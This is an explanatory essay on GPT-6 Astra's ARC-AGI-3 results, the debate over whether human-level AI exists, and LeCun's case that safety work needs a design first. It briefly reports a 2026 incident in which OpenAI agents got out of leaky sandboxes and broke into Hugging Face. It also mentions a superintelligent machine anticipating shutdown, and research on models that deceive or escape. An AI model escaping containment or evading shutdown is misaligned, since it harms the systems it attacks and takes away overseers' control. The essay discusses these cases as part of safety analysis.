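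The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the conversation could hold at most 42 pictures. A late level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness would have deleted the level's first pictures by the time a model reached the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but official scores come from the harder private games, so the figures do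 not show which model was better.

ARC Prize had good reasons to keep its harness plain. Companies offer different features, and a common interface lets it compare models on equal terms. It also worried about harnesses that contain a person's solution. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three of the public games. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a version of a public game without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, it scored 0 per cent either way.

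OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no advice about the games. Chollet accepted this, replying that harnesses built for the test were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if ARC Prize reported them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The provider adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because no human tester had to forget their own thoughts after every move. The standard harness also tests whether a model can decide for itself what it will need to remember, which matters too. GPT-6 Astra was clearly weaker at that. It scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but never below 96.7 per cent with the adapter, even with reasoning set to "none". If "none" leaves no private reasoning to keep, most of the improvement at that setting must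 have come from a better record of the game itself.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize also compared the adapter run directly with its human testers. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average than the median person who finished, and it used fewer on 96 per cent of levels. This median is nearly the same as the human figure in the April scoring rules, but it is easier to beat than the second-best player, whom ARC Prize used for comparison at launch.

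Leading models tend either to fail a game or, once they grasp how it works, to play it about as efficiently as people do. The organisers had not expected this. They wrote that before the launch they had thought efficiency would still separate machines from people, because even a machine that solved a game would probably need many more actions than a person to explore it. That is still true of programs that try everything.

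Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It described each game in a kind of shorthand that recorded the position of every object, the rule for each control and the moves it planned to make, in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This closely resembles the planning with a world model that LeCun has called for, though Astra is a language model and wrote its world model in symbols.

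The comparison probably favours Astra somewhat. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. This gave them a financial reason to finish games but not to save actions, so some may have pressed keys freely where a little thought would have been enough. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists time, computing power and data among the resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, but its scoring counts only actions, so a model can think at length without lowering its score. Astra has matched people on the amount of experience it needs within a game, but the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, compared with about $18 for a person who completed a game.

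Experience before the test is harder to measure. Chollet's formula divides by everything a system has practised, but ARC Prize can count only what happens during the test. It tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared for these games, though it cannot inspect a company's training data. Such preparation can raise scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the entries in its competition as purpose-built, with strict limits on computing power. By December, the best entry had scored 72.56 per cent on version 3, on private games that its developers had not seen. A leading model could have gained something from similar practice, whether or not anyone planned it.

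Even so, Astra's result counts against a claim that ARC Prize made in March. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that reasoning models can automate a task only where their training covers the subject well and they get exact feedback on their answers. The games do signal when a player has finished a level, but the designers had tried hard to remove any subject that training could cover, so a system that depended on familiar material should have done badly. One can defend the claim by supposing that Astra had practised on a vast range of small games, but then "familiar" has to include a game whose rules and goal the model has never met.

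### What version 4 is for

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to join those who say AGI has arrived. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI had been reached. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and 135 small games are a narrow sample of those skills. The games have fixed rules, the same action in the same position always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. Few things people learn at work are like that. People can also solve most of the games in a few minutes, so a model can get by on its notes, and a perfect score is no evidence of the continual learning that Sutton wants.

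In its results post of 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that ARC-AGI-4 should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. In September, they said they were also considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself.

A test of invention will be harder to design than the earlier versions. A program could mark the puzzles and games because their makers knew the solutions in advance, but someone has to judge whether an idea is new and any good. The organisers also have to define invention. In their December post, they gave the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a machine working exhaustively through a problem that people had already stated formally, using the same abilities as in version 3. But a proof that nobody had found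 before may well contain new ideas.

The comparison with people may change too. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. All three versions so far were designed to use such tasks, and the human testers needed no training. But most people have never had an idea that was new to the world. If untrained testers fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's low score will no longer show that it is less capable than they are.

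## Has human-level AI already been built?

ARC Prize would not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but seven months before its release, four academics had argued in *Nature* that much weaker models already qualified as AGI and that the evidence was clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of an AGI as a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, an AGI may still make mistakes and fail at some tasks, as every person does. It may also work quite differently from a brain and fall well short of superintelligence.

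Chen and colleagues would judge a machine's understanding as we judge a person's, by what it says and the problems it solves. They use three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They thought the models of early 2026 had reached the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November would count toward the third, though a mathematician guided Claude for much of the way.

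The Turing test is a well-known experiment for the first level. A judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. According to UC San Diego, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a persona, and much less often when they had not. GPT-4.5 clearly passed with the persona, but the test is not very demanding. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled the judges 23 per cent of the time.

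Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections, and philosophers debate them in the comments. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to master the game is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same. But learning an unfamiliar job quickly is itself a human ability, so a slow learner lacks one of the abilities on the list.

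Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking could hardly move and was no less intelligent for it. But Hawking could walk until his twenties, so his case doesn't show that someone could learn to think that well without ever having moved. Daniel Story points out in the comments that the article also defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it a bias to expect one of those things. Restricting the definition to mental tasks largely avoids this second problem.

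Another objection is that models make things up. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A commenter replied that a professor can usually tell you which parts of her answer she is unsure of. *CogGym* provides some evidence for this difference, because language models' judgements in its psychology experiments were systematically more confident and less graded than people's.

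Andrew Gordon Wilson, who works on machine learning at New York University, makes the narrower claim that current systems beat most people on most problems that can be solved on paper. This is hard to dispute, since the median adult cannot write a program or solve a university physics problem, and the best models can do both. Nobody has a list of all such problems, so "most problems" is a judgement, but exam results support it. The claim does not cover physical tasks or work that takes months to learn on the job.

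### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI, saying "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but he left users to decide (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

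OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. The launch of GPT-6 Astra did not establish that it meets this definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim AGI. It reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. These scores don't show how people would have done on the same tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found that the launch did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work.

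When reporters asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, Brockman said AGI was not a sharply defined, measurable threshold. He told the Financial Times it was more of a mission concept, almost a spiritual one, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The definition of AGI used to have legal consequences. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would keep certain rights until OpenAI declared AGI, and that an expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, says Brockman acknowledged at the Astra launch that this contractual trigger no longer existed. Bauschard reads "the AGI era" as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that could do little by today's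 standards. Brockman may turn out to be right, but no test in 2026 could have disproved that claim.

### Is it only statistics?

*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is a reply to the *Nature* article. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on standard tests, or benchmarks, with general intelligence. They think models produce an ever better "statistical approximation" of intelligent behaviour, which is different from intelligence.

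They point out that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argues at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, listing a good reply to everything anyone might type, could hold a conversation without being intelligent at all.

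Such a table could not exist, though. Suppose it had to cover only messages of 50 words, using a vocabulary of 1,000:

1,000^50 = 10^150 possible messages

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Most of those messages would be nonsense, but the table would still be impossibly large even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense. A model with a trillion parameters must therefore work out most of its answers. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible but says he is making the conceptual point that good output alone can't prove intelligence. He adds that language models show that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the universe and still produce mostly good output. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

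*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) suggests testing the hypothesis that a language model is a look-up table. If a model only retrieves stored text, it should fail when the answer is not in its training data. Models do sometimes copy long passages. But there was no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to retrieve, and Astra won games whose rules it had to discover.

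The phrase "statistical approximation" could describe something more sophisticated than a lookup table and still identify a limit, but only if someone showed that a system of that kind cannot do a particular thing. Otherwise, it only describes how the system works. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating such a description as evidence of a limit. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes the same point about language. People learn to speak from sound waves, but it doesn't follow that sound waves are all they can represent.

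Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they predict particular failures. They cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information, but became unstable after minor changes. This suggests the models were relying on something other than the missing information, which might well lead them to misjudge other patients. In another study, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while models gave confident verdicts. These are real weaknesses in the models tested, but later models may not have them, so researchers have to repeat the tests.

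Their economic evidence is weaker. They quote an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is a forecast based on earlier systems. Productivity could also grow slowly because companies are slow to reorganise.

### Did the critics move their standard?

People who think human-level AI has already been built often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's version of this complaint, which is that once a machine can do something that seemed uniquely human, people decide the ability was merely mechanical. Chess lost much of its standing as a test of thought after Deep Blue won in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

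Some changes to the standard for human-level AI are fair. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so dropping chess as a test was the right response. Adopting a new standard only after a machine has met the old one is more suspicious, so it matters what standard a critic set beforehand.

Marcus committed to a test in advance when he offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022 on whether AI could manage five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them. By December 2026 the proof task looked nearly done, and the novel and the code looked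 within reach, but no robot was close to being a competent cook. Marcus could therefore lose the bet and still be right that AI lacks generality.

He and his co-authors are less convincing about history. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that others later redefined it in economic terms, but the practical standard is at least as old as the one they prefer. They can cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure, which rewards success across many environments. But Nils Nilsson proposed paid work as the standard in 2005, and the physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term AGI in 1997, used it for systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

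The charge of shifting standards also applies to OpenAI. Its charter had a demanding definition of AGI, but when asked whether Astra met it, the company's president said that AGI was closer to a spiritual concept.

### LeCun's objection to "general"

LeCun thinks both sides are arguing about a badly chosen word. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive. It says that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, isn't good at chess compared with a computer program, and that we think he is good because other people are even worse.

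Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every world a computer could simulate, as AIXI would. A general one could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis and Musk think the human brain can. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

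When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean that it covers a wide range of the problems that come up. Humans can solve only a sliver of all possible problems, but nearly all the others are of no interest to anyone. Most are even less useful than memorising a billion random digits.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when you average over every possible problem. The average gives full weight to worlds without any pattern, where learning is useless. In a world with patterns, skill at one task often helps with another. Developers now use a single language model to translate, summarise and write programs, tasks that once required separate systems.

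One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do. Its proponents reject OpenAI's definition partly because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Testing for "anything important" raises much the same problem, although the speed of learning can at least be measured.

The argument that people are specialists doesn't help to decide whether anyone has built a human-level machine. If it is right, a machine could reach human level by having the same specialities.

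### What a test score can show

Much of the dispute is about what can be inferred from a test score. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distrust high scores, while Chen and colleagues think critics make too much of failures. Both have a point, and psychologists faced both problems long before anyone tested a language model.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and called for better evidence of this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check this. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. The tests should also agree with one another more than they agree with tests of other abilities. The second check is hard to pass because the newest models tend to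 be better at almost everything. A maths test and a reading test may therefore rank models in the same order, although they measure different abilities.

Contamination can also make test scores misleading. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Keeping the questions private helps, but the model may still have trained on thousands of similar ones.

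Even a sound, private test records only performance, meaning what a system did on one occasion. Researchers usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails from anxiety.

In the early 1900s, a famous horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, until investigators found that he was responding to tiny movements that his questioner made without realising. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) compares him to image classifiers that rival people at naming objects but rely mostly on textures, and fail after changes to the image that are too small for a person to see.

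Testers can just as easily conclude, wrongly, that a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this problem in false-belief tests, where the subject has to work out that somebody believes something untrue. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Experimenters also often give instructions and practice rounds to people but not to models. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard harness hid much of what Astra could do.

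*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another mistake in comparisons with people, which is to judge other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation. People can score lower than expected. In *FlowBench* (2026), people answered questions about where things were in a scene, including after something had moved. They were right 84 per cent of the time when the movement did not affect the answer, but only 68.5 per cent of the time when it did. On one kind of question about depth, every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the move. Nobody would conclude from this that people don't understand movement, but a model that made the same errors might be judged not to.

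The remedy is to change the test so that the rival explanations predict different results. Investigators tested the horse Clever Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and he failed. Moore and Stuttard used the same approach to test why the cats rubbed a pole.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around AI failures that look absurd. The researchers, who all work for Google, started with AI mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote similar questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

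The final version of the exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Every question had to be simple to explain, easy for someone without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. For the question that began each family, at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to answer incorrectly at least once in four tries.

The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they solved at least one version of the problem in every family. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best model scored 92.4 per cent on this measure, and one of the weaker models in the study scored 18.6 per cent.

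Some fall is unavoidable. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is:

0.97^4 ≈ 0.885, or 88.5 per cent

A person who was right 97 per cent of the time would lose as much. The choice of questions also exaggerates the problem, because Kelly and colleagues looked for ones that a model had already answered incorrectly. A random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors.

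The exam separates ability from reliability unusually well. The best models solved every kind of problem at least once, so most of their failures came from unreliability rather than inability. Such errors still matter to an employer, because someone has to check all the work of a clerk who misreads one sign in thirty and doesn't know which one.

Vision may be different. It accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than with text, which suggests that the models sometimes fail to see what they need to reason about. On *FlowBench*'s real photographs, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, especially at judging distances in centimetres, but in the simulated scenes people did better than all the models that had no extra training for the task. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different selections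 of questions.

### Definition by definition

Whether human-level AI has already been built depends on the definition. Once someone has chosen a definition, the question is factual, and there is now fairly good evidence about whether each of the main definitions has been met.

| Definition | Met by December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for a person in a text conversation | Yes | Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time |
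| Expert performance in several academic fields | Yes | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems, new proofs |
| Beats most people on most written problems | Very probably | Exams in many subjects, though nobody has a fair sample of all problems |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its researchers' tasks lasting two hours or more; no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
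| Matches a well-educated adult in every mental ability | No sign of it | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with zero for storing memories; no newer total |
| Has the full human range and is consistent across it | No | 85.8% on easy questions when consistency counts; weak long-term memory |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | Astra matched people in small games, but nobody has shown the same for household work or a new job |

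According to Bauschard, Hassabis's definition requires consistency. Chen and colleagues would say that this is too strict, since few people are consistent across the full human range either. Their objection has some merit, but they themselves started from a system that can do almost all the mental tasks people can, including remembering next month what somebody taught you today. Today's models can do this only with notes, and even then they are not yet as good as an experienced employee.

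If human-level AI must be able to both learn and perform people's mental tasks, nobody has yet demonstrated it. Astra's results in unfamiliar games are the best evidence that such a machine is close, though continual learning remains unsolved, which is the best evidence that it is not.

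## Is it too early to plan for safety without a design?

LeCun demanded a design as part of an argument about safety. He thinks work on controlling human-level AI has to wait until somebody knows roughly how to build it.

1. Engineers make a technology safe by building a particular design and refining it many times.
2. Nobody has a credible design for human-level AI.
3. It is therefore too early to work on controlling human-level AI, just as it was too early to work on turbojet safety in 1920.

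LeCun has argued along these lines for a decade. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which he put any danger at least a few decades away. In a 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, he asked how anyone could "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist" (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). They were criticising an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

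By October 2026 he was putting it more strongly. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also wasn't concerned about that year's incidents with rogue AI agents, including a July hack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said the agents had done what they were asked, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. Later that month he said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

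This confidence doesn't follow from the numbered argument. If it is too early to work out how to control a machine, it is also too early to know that controlling it will be easy. LeCun could answer that he has a design in mind. He told TIME in 2023 that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its rules. If so, researchers can already look for faults in that design, such as the difficulty of writing a fixed rule that detects pain.

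### Safety work that came before the machine

The history of jet airliners shows why LeCun puts so much weight on refinement. The first, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, until the metal tore. In 1920, nobody could have run that test or known where to look for the cracks.

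But some useful work came earlier. Griffith's 1926 theory, published 11 years before Whittle's engine ran, dealt with the stalling of compressor blades, which later became a well-known cause of engine trouble. LeCun has also been careless with the dates. In a June 2023 talk reported by Fortune (2023), he said turbojets had not been invented in 1930, the year Whittle filed his patent.

Nuclear physics has a clearer example. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In early 1939, before anyone had a workable reactor design, physicists in Washington found that a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 per cent, come out seconds late. In the first reactor, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so doubling took:

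ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations

Uranium fission releases some neutrons late, so the reaction took a minute or two to double, which gave the operators time to push in a control rod. If all the neutrons had come out at once, each generation would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have doubled in little more than a second. This fact about uranium was essential to reactor safety, and it did not depend on the details of any reactor.

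Physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that a test might set fire to the atmosphere, a possibility they could not safely check by trial and error. (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023) quotes a talk by Maciej Cegłowski about this worry. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the physicists had to work out whether the reaction would keep itself going. Edward Teller raised the question in 1942, before there was a laboratory at Los Alamos to design the bomb. The answer depended mostly on the properties of nitrogen and on how fast hot gas loses energy.

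LeCun replies to such cases that AI is more like cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer as people added brakes, seat belts and traffic signals. He would try a product on a small scale and stop if it did real harm. This approach works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from. TIME's editors added a note to his interview saying that thousands of passengers died while aviation was becoming safe.

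Ng accepts that some research needs precautions before anything goes wrong. He approved of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, because an escaped virus can't be recaptured. He thinks AI is different because a government can order a company to shut down its servers. Russell, writing in Scientific American, objects that a superintelligent machine would anticipate being shut down. Ng's view implies that people can learn from AI accidents as they did from the Comet airliner crashes, but if Russell is right, they may not get to learn from the first serious one.

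### Would experts see it coming?

LeCun's argument also implies that people will know when it is time to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they won't. He points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

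Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a technology is near whenever an expert calls it distant. His point is that experts say much the same thing in both cases, because "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Suppose they say "decades away" 90 per cent of the time when that is true and 80 per cent of the time when the technology is three years off. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then put the chance of a long wait at:

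0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

Yudkowsky took his examples from technologies that arrived, so they don't show how often experts are wrong about technologies that don't. Fermi's forecast was also less dismissive than it sounds. By Leo Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant about 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi went on to do the experiments anyway.

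Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what "it" means in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best score at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent. Language models passed 80 per cent in 2019, so the forecast held narrowly. The dishwasher forecast held easily. Experts evidently judge some difficulties better than others, and they did better with language than Yudkowsky's account might suggest.

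Researchers' longer forecasts are much less reliable than their shorter ones. In a 2017 survey, 352 machine learning researchers were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing all human work. Their estimate was 44 years under one wording of the question and 121 years under another.

Stuart Russell responds by asking what people would do about a danger with a known date. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receiving an automatic out-of-office reply. If it is too early to prepare for human-level AI, LeCun should be able to say what ought to happen first and how long it will take.

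### From moonshine to a reactor

Russell concedes in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization* that human-level AI is several breakthroughs away, but he argues that breakthroughs can happen overnight. His favourite historical example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

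The full history is less sudden. Rutherford was right that the method he knew, firing protons at atoms, used far more energy than it released. Szilard had a principle, but he didn't know of an element that would make it work. He searched for years, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that his secret patent, which it held, was no longer worth keeping. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split.

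A credible blueprint for a bomb followed in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British government. They explained which form of uranium to use, how to separate it, how to bring the pieces together and roughly how large the explosion would be. They put the minimum amount of uranium at about 600 grams, when a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. Despite this error in one of its main numbers, the memorandum was good enough to start a serious government project. Frisch and Peierls also warned, five years before the first test, that radiation would linger after the explosion and kill civilians.

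Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. It was a separate design that used ordinary uranium and graphite. The first bomb exploded in July 1945. A sceptic who said in 1933 that nuclear power had no design and was about ten years off would have been nearly right about the reactor. But someone who waited for a credible design before thinking about the bomb would have had only five years and four months before the first one exploded.

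This is awkward for LeCun, who told TIME that making airliners safe took decades. If human-level AI took as long to make safe but only about five years to build from a design, it would exist long before it was safe. LeCun's answer, given during his 2023 argument with Tegmark, is that at worst nobody will find a way to make such machines safe, and so nobody will deploy them. But that spring Ng told him it was impractical to ask laboratories to slow down in such a competitive business. If companies can't slow down for six months, it is hard to see why they would leave a finished machine unused.

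### Fusion, which stayed decades away

Fusion power is a counterexample, because no power station yet runs on it more than seventy years after the first sketch of a leading design. Rutherford's own laboratory fused heavy hydrogen in 1934. By 1951 the Soviet physicists Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov had sketched the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic container for gas hot enough to fuse, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1997 a European tokamak produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. When the partners in ITER, a much larger tokamak in France, signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start it in 2016, but they now expect to start it in 2034.

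The design has a known mechanism, small versions work and bigger ones work better. Engineering was the main obstacle, so even a credible design doesn't mean that a technology is close. AI also has a record of early promises. Russell recalls that the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College thought a carefully chosen group could, in one summer, make a significant advance on some of the field's main problems, all of which researchers are still working on.

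But ITER also shows that safety work can start before there is a working machine. In 2012, France licensed it as a nuclear installation, 22 years before it is now due to start operating. Regulators could do this because they had detailed plans to examine, which fits LeCun's view that safety work needs a design.

### If the design is already here

Many people in AI would reject the claim that there is no design. If larger language models with more training lead to human-level AI, early versions are already available, and researchers can study how they deceive, cheat or escape. OpenAI's "superalignment" team took this approach in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and use it to work out how to control superintelligent AI. LeCun replied that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets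 or cars, because reliability comes from continuous refinement. OpenAI broke up the team after ten months, so the plan was never properly tested.

In June 2023, LeCun agreed with critics who said language models were not safe. "They are right. It's not," he said, adding that the technology was also not the future (Fortune, 2023). He told Ng that later systems would not follow the same blueprint and would be much easier to control. If so, much of what researchers learn about today's models will be out of date by the time it is needed.

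However, LeCun also predicted in June 2023 that developers would abandon language models almost completely within a few years. Three and a half years later, the leading AI systems still have language models at their core. In June 2026 he said that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), but in September he told an audience in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. If language models are only a slow path, a design exists and there is more time to make it safe.

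Even if LeCun is right about the future, some safety work will carry over. A study of how a language model stores facts may be useless for a JEPA, but a sandbox that blocks network access works the same way whatever model runs inside it. LeCun himself blamed the 2026 incidents on bad sandboxes, a safety problem that engineers can work on now.

His argument is more persuasive against detailed regulation. A law that required a particular safety mechanism in every AI system could force developers to keep an inferior design. He told Ng that governments should regulate products but not research. Gizmodo reported that in 2023 he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

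### Thresholds instead of a design

Lawmakers and companies have mostly avoided the question of design by basing their rules on something they can measure. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from that much training, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

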